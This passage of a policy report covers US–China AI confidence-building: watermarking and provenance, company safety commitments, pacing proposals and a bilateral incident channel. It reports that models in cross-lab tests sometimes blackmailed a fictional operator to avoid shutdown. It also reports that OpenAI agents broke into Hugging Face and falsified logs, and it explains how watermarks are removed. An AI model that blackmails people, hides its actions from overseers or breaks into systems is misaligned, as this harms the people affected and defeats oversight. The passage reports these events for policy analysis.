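A third group focuses on developing countries. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) highlights the launch of WAICO and its promise of a stronger voice for poorer countries. Commentary in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* goes further, contrasting an open path led by China with an American one built on export controls. That contrast is hard to reconcile with Xiao's view of Washington as a partner in building AI safety.

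Scholars and officials have also differed over how seriously to take extreme risks, as the scientists' statements of 2023 and 2024 showed. More recently, leading legal scholars have raised these risks in proposals for a general AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

It is hard to tell how much influence any of them has. The China AI Safety and Development Association gives a platform to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. The association's leaders say it has government support. The Carnegie Endowment finds this credible but considers the exact relationship unclear. This matters to an American institute looking for a counterpart, because an association might be able to discuss a test without being able to promise the results. When the American and Chinese governments agreed to resume talks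 in May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic.

### Does transparency favour the stronger side?

None of the official texts makes this argument directly. Readers have to infer it from China's complaints about the pursuit of advantage and from its behaviour, such as its refusal of a hotline call in 2023, which some researchers attributed to this reasoning.

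The strongest form of the argument would be that mutual disclosure helps the United States and exposes China. If both countries published how much computing power their companies use and on which chips, American officials would learn which restricted chips were still reaching China and could try to cut off the supply. Chinese officials would learn that American companies have more chips, which they already know and can do nothing about.

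This is a good argument against reporting on hardware, and perhaps against some system cards, but it is much weaker against incident reports. A warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network reveals little about anyone's chips, and the stronger side may have more accidents to report because it runs more powerful models.

American officials present transparency as mutual. When explaining the incident dialogue that Washington proposed in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence analysis site, such talks and channels would not restrain either side's innovation or change the balance of power.

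Secrecy has disadvantages for China too. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told the Los Angeles Times that many people in American AI cannot believe China is mainly interested in practical applications, and wonder whether it is hiding a secret programme to build an AI as capable as a human. China could calm such suspicions by showing more of what it does, although a government with a secret programme would show the same things.

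Another, less charitable American answer, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, is that China has won concessions before by presenting itself as the weaker party. According to the newspaper, Washington now believes that the terms of China's World Trade Organization entry and the Obama-era cybersecurity agreement put American companies at a disadvantage. A Chinese negotiator could be sincere about the imbalance and still use it to bargain.

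China's record on openness is mixed. Developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so foreigners can test them more thoroughly than most leading American models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published evaluations of frontier risks. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance patchy elsewhere. By early 2026 TC260 had a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing body had added frontier risks to its benchmark. These steps make it more likely that China will have results to share, but do not show that it will share them.

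### Export controls and trust

China objected to export controls before the AI talks began. The 2021 paper objects to "overstretching the notion of national security", and the 2023 Initiative objects to technological monopolies. The reasoning is that a government trying to keep advanced chips from another country has already decided to treat it as a threat, so its offer of trust sounds insincere.

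Part of the American reply is that China obtains the technology anyway. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. It said the copying deliberately strips out the original's security protocols, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described a more basic view in Washington, that AI is a race with a single winner. On that view, the controls matter more than any dialogue. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Mehta saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks.

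But countries do not need to be friendly to agree on CBMs. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still agreed on a hotline and on rules for their navies. China likewise accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima while the chip controls were in force, and agreed to new talks in 2026 without their removal. The controls took up much of the time in Geneva and may rule out deeper technical cooperation, but China has not made their removal a condition for simple measures.

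The United States has been no more consistent than China. When Trump and Xi met in late 2025, Xi said that AI offered good prospects for cooperation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up. Within a year, the United States was asking China for an incident channel.

### Development first

Under the 2023 Initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. This principle has become the centre of China's AI diplomacy. Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, and China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a Chinese government plan from the same week that includes better access to data and computing power.

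Critics in the United States suspect that China is exporting its political system along with its AI. Yaqiu Wang argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads with them, and that China's proposals put sovereignty and state control first. She also says the proposals give too little attention to groups outside government. The Action Plan does invite companies and think tanks to take part, but gives them no means of holding a government to its promises. Other Americans are more hopeful about the same diplomacy. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies extreme AI risks, draws on Xi's speech at the July 2026 conference.

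Training places for third countries do almost nothing to reassure Washington, but they may matter a great deal to the countries that receive them. Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop had asked for this kind of help, and a government that cannot tell a software fault from an attack cannot know whether it has an incident to report. China is offering to train specialists who can tell the difference, but it has not yet said whom they should contact when something goes wrong.

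## 2024–2026: content provenance and watermarking as a measure between states

Labels for AI-generated content have supporters in China and the West, and by August 2026 both China and the European Union required them by law. Lawmakers mostly wanted to protect the public from deception. The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had proposed the same techniques in 2023 to keep a forged order, speech or photograph from starting or worsening a crisis between governments.

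### Forgeries, and a mistaken intelligence report

In a crisis, officials may have only minutes to judge whether a statement or picture is real. If they can verify genuine messages, they are less likely to act on a forgery. Shoker and colleagues also hoped that provenance and watermarking techniques would help establish norms for using generated content during international crises.

The fake surrender video of President Zelenskyy in March 2022 did little harm. Ukraine's government had warned earlier that month that such a forgery might appear, and Zelenskyy soon answered with a genuine video. The reply worked because he was free to speak and people knew where to find him. A leader without contact with the outside world could not have corrected a forgery so quickly.

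Forgeries were far more common four years later. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that false footage flooded social media when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The footage showed explosions in Tel Aviv and Iranian missiles hitting American warships, and fake satellite images showed damage to American forces. The satellite images are the most worrying for governments, which use satellite imagery as evidence.

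A more alarming episode from the same war involved an AI error rather than a forgery. War on the Rocks wrote that a false, AI-generated intelligence report had nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) described the report, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials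 checked the report and found the mistake.

CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the remark about almost starting a war was one source's opinion. Even if every detail is right, the case does not support the argument about forgeries, because nobody was trying to deceive the Americans. A label might still have helped, since the officers who received the report were used to trusting its format and might have checked it sooner if they had known a chatbot was involved. But requiring that label would have been an internal rule for one country's armed forces rather than a measure between states.

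### Signed provenance

The main standard for content provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC. It uses digital signatures in much the same way as a secure website does:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file.
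2. It writes a manifest, a record that contains the hash and details such as the device or AI model that made the file.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the signer holds. A certificate links the matching public key to a named organisation.
4. If someone edits the file with a compatible program, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key and looks up whether it trusts the organisation that issued the certificate.

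If the check succeeds, the recipient knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the content may still be false. In August 2026 Donald Trump shared an AI-generated video of an American attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, that had not taken place. OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes the incident. A White House signature would have confirmed to Iran that the video came from the president, and the manifest could have shown that an AI tool had made it, but Iran would still have had to work out whether it was a threat.

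The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot does not carry it over and many websites delete it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight social platforms with the provenance data attached, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A file without a manifest is not suspicious, because most genuine files do not have one either.

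### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a website deletes the attached data. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

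Ordinary text should be about half green. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one ordinary text in ten million would score so high. If someone rewrites the passage and only 112 tokens remain green, z falls to 1.7, which about one ordinary text in twenty would reach.

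A message's length affects detection as much as rewriting does. If 14 of a message's 20 tokens are green, the share is 70%, as in the first example, but chance alone would produce at least that many in about one of every 17 messages of that length. An order to surrender or open fire can easily be that short. Military orders also use set phrases, which give the model few alternatives to choose from and so leave little room for a watermark.

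Watermarking has done well in tests when nobody tries to remove the mark. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Google DeepMind compared nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Developers can therefore watermark text on a large scale without making it noticeably worse.

Image watermarks are faint patterns spread across the picture, and attackers can often remove them. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding noise to a marked image and having another model rebuild it removed nearly all the marks from one scheme that had resisted earlier attacks. In a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference the same year, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

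Shoker and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that JPEG compression could erase some watermarks from images. They also warned that attackers could add a watermark to authentic content. In a crisis, this could be worse than removing one, because a government could make a real photograph of an attack look like an AI forgery.

### Forgers who control their own model

All these tests assume that the generator marked its output. A forger who downloads an open-weight model can skip the marking step or delete it from the code, and a state can train its own model without one. The resulting forgery has no watermark or manifest, so a tool that checks for them cannot distinguish it from the many genuine files that also have neither.

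The governments that worry each other most have these resources, and some have already been accused of using forgeries. A report to the US Congress accuses China of using fake accounts to spread AI-generated pictures of wreckage from Indian fighter jets after India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, allegedly to help sell Chinese weapons (Northeast Herald, *US report says China masterminded 'disinformation campaign' on Rafale after Operation Sindoor*). The AI Incident Database lists the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, as an alleged user of AI-made images during the 2026 war. Shoker and colleagues point out that states sometimes choose a technology because it is hard to trace.

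Marking fakes works best against careless or casual users. Against a capable government, signing genuine messages is more useful, because a forger does not have the signing key. But an unsigned message may still be real, and a government embarrassed by a genuine leak can call it a forgery.

### Labelling rules since 2024

Companies acted before governments. In July 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or provenance for images and audio. At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to work on provenance and watermarks, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. The accord covered faked candidates and officials and false information about how to vote. No government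 was a party to it, and it included no penalties.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies require a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people, and a hidden record in the file's metadata. The record identifies the company that provided the service and gives the content a number. Platforms must check for this record and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks.

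Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Those who use the systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code for meeting these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code combines several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, because no technique is reliable alone.

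The duties began on 2 August 2026, with one exception created by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains. The original proposal set this deadline at 2 February 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus did not delay the duty to label deepfakes. Content already in circulation does not need a mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where possible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

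The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* names ten of the providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and none of the ten is Chinese. Companies are also converging on shared tools. Google has worked with OpenAI, NVIDIA and Apple on its SynthID watermark, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026).

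### Are these rules confidence-building measures?

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce misunderstanding between states, but none of these rules has that purpose. The European code's stated aim is to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and promote trustworthy AI (quoted in Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). China's rules are for its own internet users. In 2026, China closed accounts for spreading AI-generated stories about its armed forces, partly because the stories harmed military morale, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026).

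The rules also leave out the most dangerous forgers, governments. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU government's propaganda unit would not have to label what it made with such a system. China's rules cover internet services, and the Munich accord covered companies.

There is a case for counting labelling laws as confidence-building measures anyway. Labels make it less likely that a joke video will be mistaken for news of an attack, which helps every government. Foreign officials can also check whether companies are complying, which they cannot do for most promises about military AI. But a chatbot company's compliance is no evidence of its government's intentions, and many consumer laws could also be said to reduce misunderstanding unintentionally.

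Labelling laws such as China's are better described as domestic regulation that could support a CBM. Suppose a video of an Indian general announcing an attack appears in Pakistan, and its metadata shows that a Chinese service made it. Under China's rules, the service may be able to trace the number in the file to a user. If Pakistan could ask Beijing to do this within an hour and pass the answer on to India, that exchange, which the labelling law makes possible, would be the CBM.

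The formats would first have to be compatible, as Webster and Hass had urged for American and Chinese labels. China's standard specifies its own metadata fields, which software built for C2PA manifests may not read.

### Signatures between governments

Digital signatures suit rival states better than watermarks. To detect most watermarks, a government needs the secret key or access to a detector, and either would help it learn to remove or imitate the mark. If its rival kept the detector and checked suspicious files on request, the government would have to trust the results. Anyone can verify a signature with the public key, which doesn't help them forge one.

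An interstate scheme might begin with each government giving the others the public keys of a few offices, such as the president's press office and the defence ministry. They would exchange the keys in person or over an existing secure line so that a forger could not substitute his own. They would have to agree on which messages to sign. Each message would need a date and a number so that nobody could pass off a genuine order from an old exercise as a new one during a crisis. If someone stole a key, its owner would need a quick way to cancel it and a contact in each capital to warn.

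Governments would probably not leave the list of trusted signers to an industry group dominated by Western companies. They could instead copy the system used for electronic passports. Each country signs the data on its passports' chips, and states exchange what they need to check the signatures through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The United States, China and Russia all take part. An American border officer can confirm that China issued a passport without having to trust the Chinese government about anything else.

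Several government texts come close to this idea, but none of the following calls for rivals to recognise each other's signatures on official statements. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on civilian AI that encourages "internationally interoperable" ways to authenticate content, so that users can tell where it came from. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, planned guidance for American agencies on authenticating their own digital content to build public confidence. In January 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia jointly recommended C2PA's technique, but this is adoption among partners only in the weak sense that they gave the same advice. The passages War on the Rocks quotes from the American and Chinese accounts of the September 2026 summit mention preventing the misuse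 of AI and a channel for incidents, but not authentication.

Shoker and colleagues note that states can commit "even unilaterally" to using provenance tools in their diplomatic and security work. If a defence ministry digitally signed all its statements for a year, foreign governments would have a reason to doubt an unsigned one. But the ministry would also find it harder to disown a statement it regretted, and some governments may prefer to keep that option.

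## 2023–2026: AI companies as authors of the lists and as parties to them

Most of the measures on the 2023 workshop list need facts that only developers have. A government cannot, for example, write a system card for a company's model. Developers therefore helped to write the list and have since made promises of their own. Under those promises, companies have shared information with the public, competitors or their own governments. None of these promises entitles a foreign government to information that the public cannot also read.

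### Who wrote the 2023 list

The paper by Shoker and colleagues lists 23 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, the workshop's host. Two came from Anthropic, two from Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, and one from Microsoft. Seven were at Berkeley, and the other six were at American and British think tanks and research centres. None worked for Google, Meta or a Chinese developer, though a Chinese company may have sent one of the participants who stayed anonymous. Staff from Chinese developers later contributed to the UN-centred framework that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led.

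Shoker and colleagues use a definition under which CBMs can be "state-to-state or non-governmental", and they say AI labs could carry out the measures themselves. This is practical because governments own few of the models in question. It also broadens the concept considerably, since two Californian companies that compare test results would be building confidence under this definition even if Chinese officials never heard about it.

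### What companies promised from 2023 to 2025

| Arrangement | Companies | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American developers, with others joining later | The public, governments and other companies |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20, including three from China | The public; more detail for "trusted actors" |
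| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | About 20 organisations in the first round, none Chinese | The public, through the OECD |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The other members |

In the White House commitments, the companies agreed to red-team new models, protect their weights, and publish reports on what the models could do and where they failed. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. These promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. The Biden administration said it had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, and China was not among them. Foreign governments could read the published reports but had no recourse if a company failed to publish one.

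What companies shared before public release usually went to the US government first. In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a framework by February 2025 explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid reaching it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments are therefore a constraint as well as a transparency measure, although each company chose its own thresholds. Zhipu AI signed at the summit, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The commitments are the only arrangement in the table with companies from both China and the United States.

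However, the signatories were to share information that was too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments". An American company would therefore inform the US government and a Chinese company the Chinese government, and each government would learn no more about the other country's companies than the public did.

Even the public part has been unreliable, and not only among the Chinese signatories. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a model card. Google said it was keeping its promises. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed similar commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The two countries therefore had parallel promises but no shared way to compare them.

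The G7 framework is the easiest for a rival government to use. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD puts the answers online, where anyone, including a Chinese official, can read them. But the scheme has no inspectors, and companies describe their general procedures in their own words, so an official worried about a particular new model would find little about it.

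The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the agreement closest to the workshop's idea of incident sharing. Its members tell each other about vulnerabilities, attacks and worrying capabilities. Workshop participants had wondered why any company would admit a failure to its competitors. Six large American companies evidently found sharing worthwhile, perhaps because they face the same attackers. The Forum has no Chinese member, and a foreign government cannot count on hearing what its members report.

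### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's standard developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

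Anthropic mostly put the models into invented situations and looked for flattery, help with misuse, and attempts to avoid being shut down. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with requests such as planning an attack or making drugs. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator when the test gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity.

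OpenAI's tests covered instructions, jailbreaks and factual errors. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes. Neither company presented the results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on those models.

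The design would suit rival states better than most proposals for joint testing. Each side ran its own tests on models that were already on sale, so neither had to hand over its questions beforehand or show the other anything unreleased. Chinese and American laboratories could do the same and compare results.

At present, testing between American and Chinese developers could go only one way. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the company had barred users in China and companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China. A Chinese developer therefore cannot test Claude as OpenAI did, but an American one can test DeepSeek's open models without permission.

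### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

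The signatories signed as individuals, but OpenAI also responded as a company. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, it said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on such tools. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, a problem that Axios' headline calls a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Governments considering restraint have the same problem with each other.

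The letter did not include a design for the tools. Fist, Khan and colleagues filled in some of the detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They recommended faster work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements, and diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible. They also wanted the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. They were not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

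Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, and that this did not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
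2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard compliance would be to verify.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

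In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its findings.

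OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see material including unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the work. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which the company had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

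The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

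For a foreign government, the METR arrangement improves on the Seoul commitments because outsiders can publish an account of the company without its permission, though that account may not be reassuring. On 5 November METR published an earlier, separate study, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details would have helped others go faster. An official in Beijing could therefore learn that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how it was doing so.

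### What the companies want from governments on China

Anthropic wants the American government to talk to China about safety and to keep advanced chips away from it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, repeats both requests and welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a line for reporting incidents. The September essay also called for limits on chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

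Anthropic has asked for the controls more consistently. In a policy paper about 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power depends on keeping American chips from China. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American side in Geneva, told senators in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control.

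OpenAI has published less about what it wants the two governments to agree on. Its July statement supports American leadership of the work on pacing but does not mention China. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and asked for export rules that would spread American AI among democracies.

Critics doubt that a company can ask for both things at once. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci wrote that the export controls might be justified but that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes an earlier Amodei essay for leaving out the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI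 Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attacked the September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

China accepted new talks in 2026 with the controls in place, so it is possible to combine the two. But a plan that names slowing China's progress as one of its aims gives Chinese officials good reason to suspect the rest of it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* makes a more hopeful case for coordination, noting that only about two dozen laboratories across both countries work at the frontier, which keeps the number of parties small.

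### Do the companies' lists spare them binding duties?

Companies have to take part in these measures because they hold most of the evidence. METR could measure Anthropic's pace only because the company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and let its researchers give interviews. Investigating OpenAI's summer incident was hard even with the company's help, and a ministry without any cooperation would learn far less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

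Evidence also supports the suspicion that voluntary lists keep binding rules away. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state AI laws. Companies can also easily scale back voluntary promises. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the company had not kept its pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. Altman then reaffirmed the pledge. Two months after Altman promised access like an employee's, OpenAI was approving whom some assessors could speak to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not leave such choices to the company under investigation.

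Anthropic's recent conduct fits this suspicion less well. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI that builds its successors. The legislation would bind Anthropic too, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a legal limit on its own speed. Critics can answer that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that rules modelled on its own practices would suit it better than its competitors, and they may be right.

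The companies' knowledge justifies requiring them to take part, but not letting them decide what to disclose. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and a California law in force since January 2026 shows how it can. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as they had promised in Seoul, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. California could pass this information on, but the law does not require it to share any reports with the Chinese government.

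## 2026: the US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. It is the closest they have come to the crisis hotline that the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop proposed in 2023. By early December the two governments had not said publicly who would answer a call, what would justify one, or whether the line was working.

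### From Mythos to the September proposal

Alarm over Mythos prompted American officials to take up the idea shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. They wanted a channel like those they already had with China on other subjects, but a senior official told the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that its form was "yet to be determined". In Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

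Two intrusions by AI agents over the summer gave the channel a clearer purpose, because either could have been mistaken for the work of a foreign government. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

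On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which avoided a repeat of Geneva, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

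China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent led the meeting, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both are economic officials, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. But the trade consultations had lasted longer than the Geneva talks, reaching an eighth round when Geneva had no second.

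In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese columnist offers another explanation for the proposal. He points out that CNN revealed the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship on 18 September, two days before the talks, but admits that neither government has connected the two events. The timing is weak evidence, because American officials had been discussing a channel since May and had given Mythos as the reason.

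### What the governments announced

Xi made a state visit to Washington that week. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's foreign ministry published its own account the next day.

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on risks and benefits | "China-US AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits |
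| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

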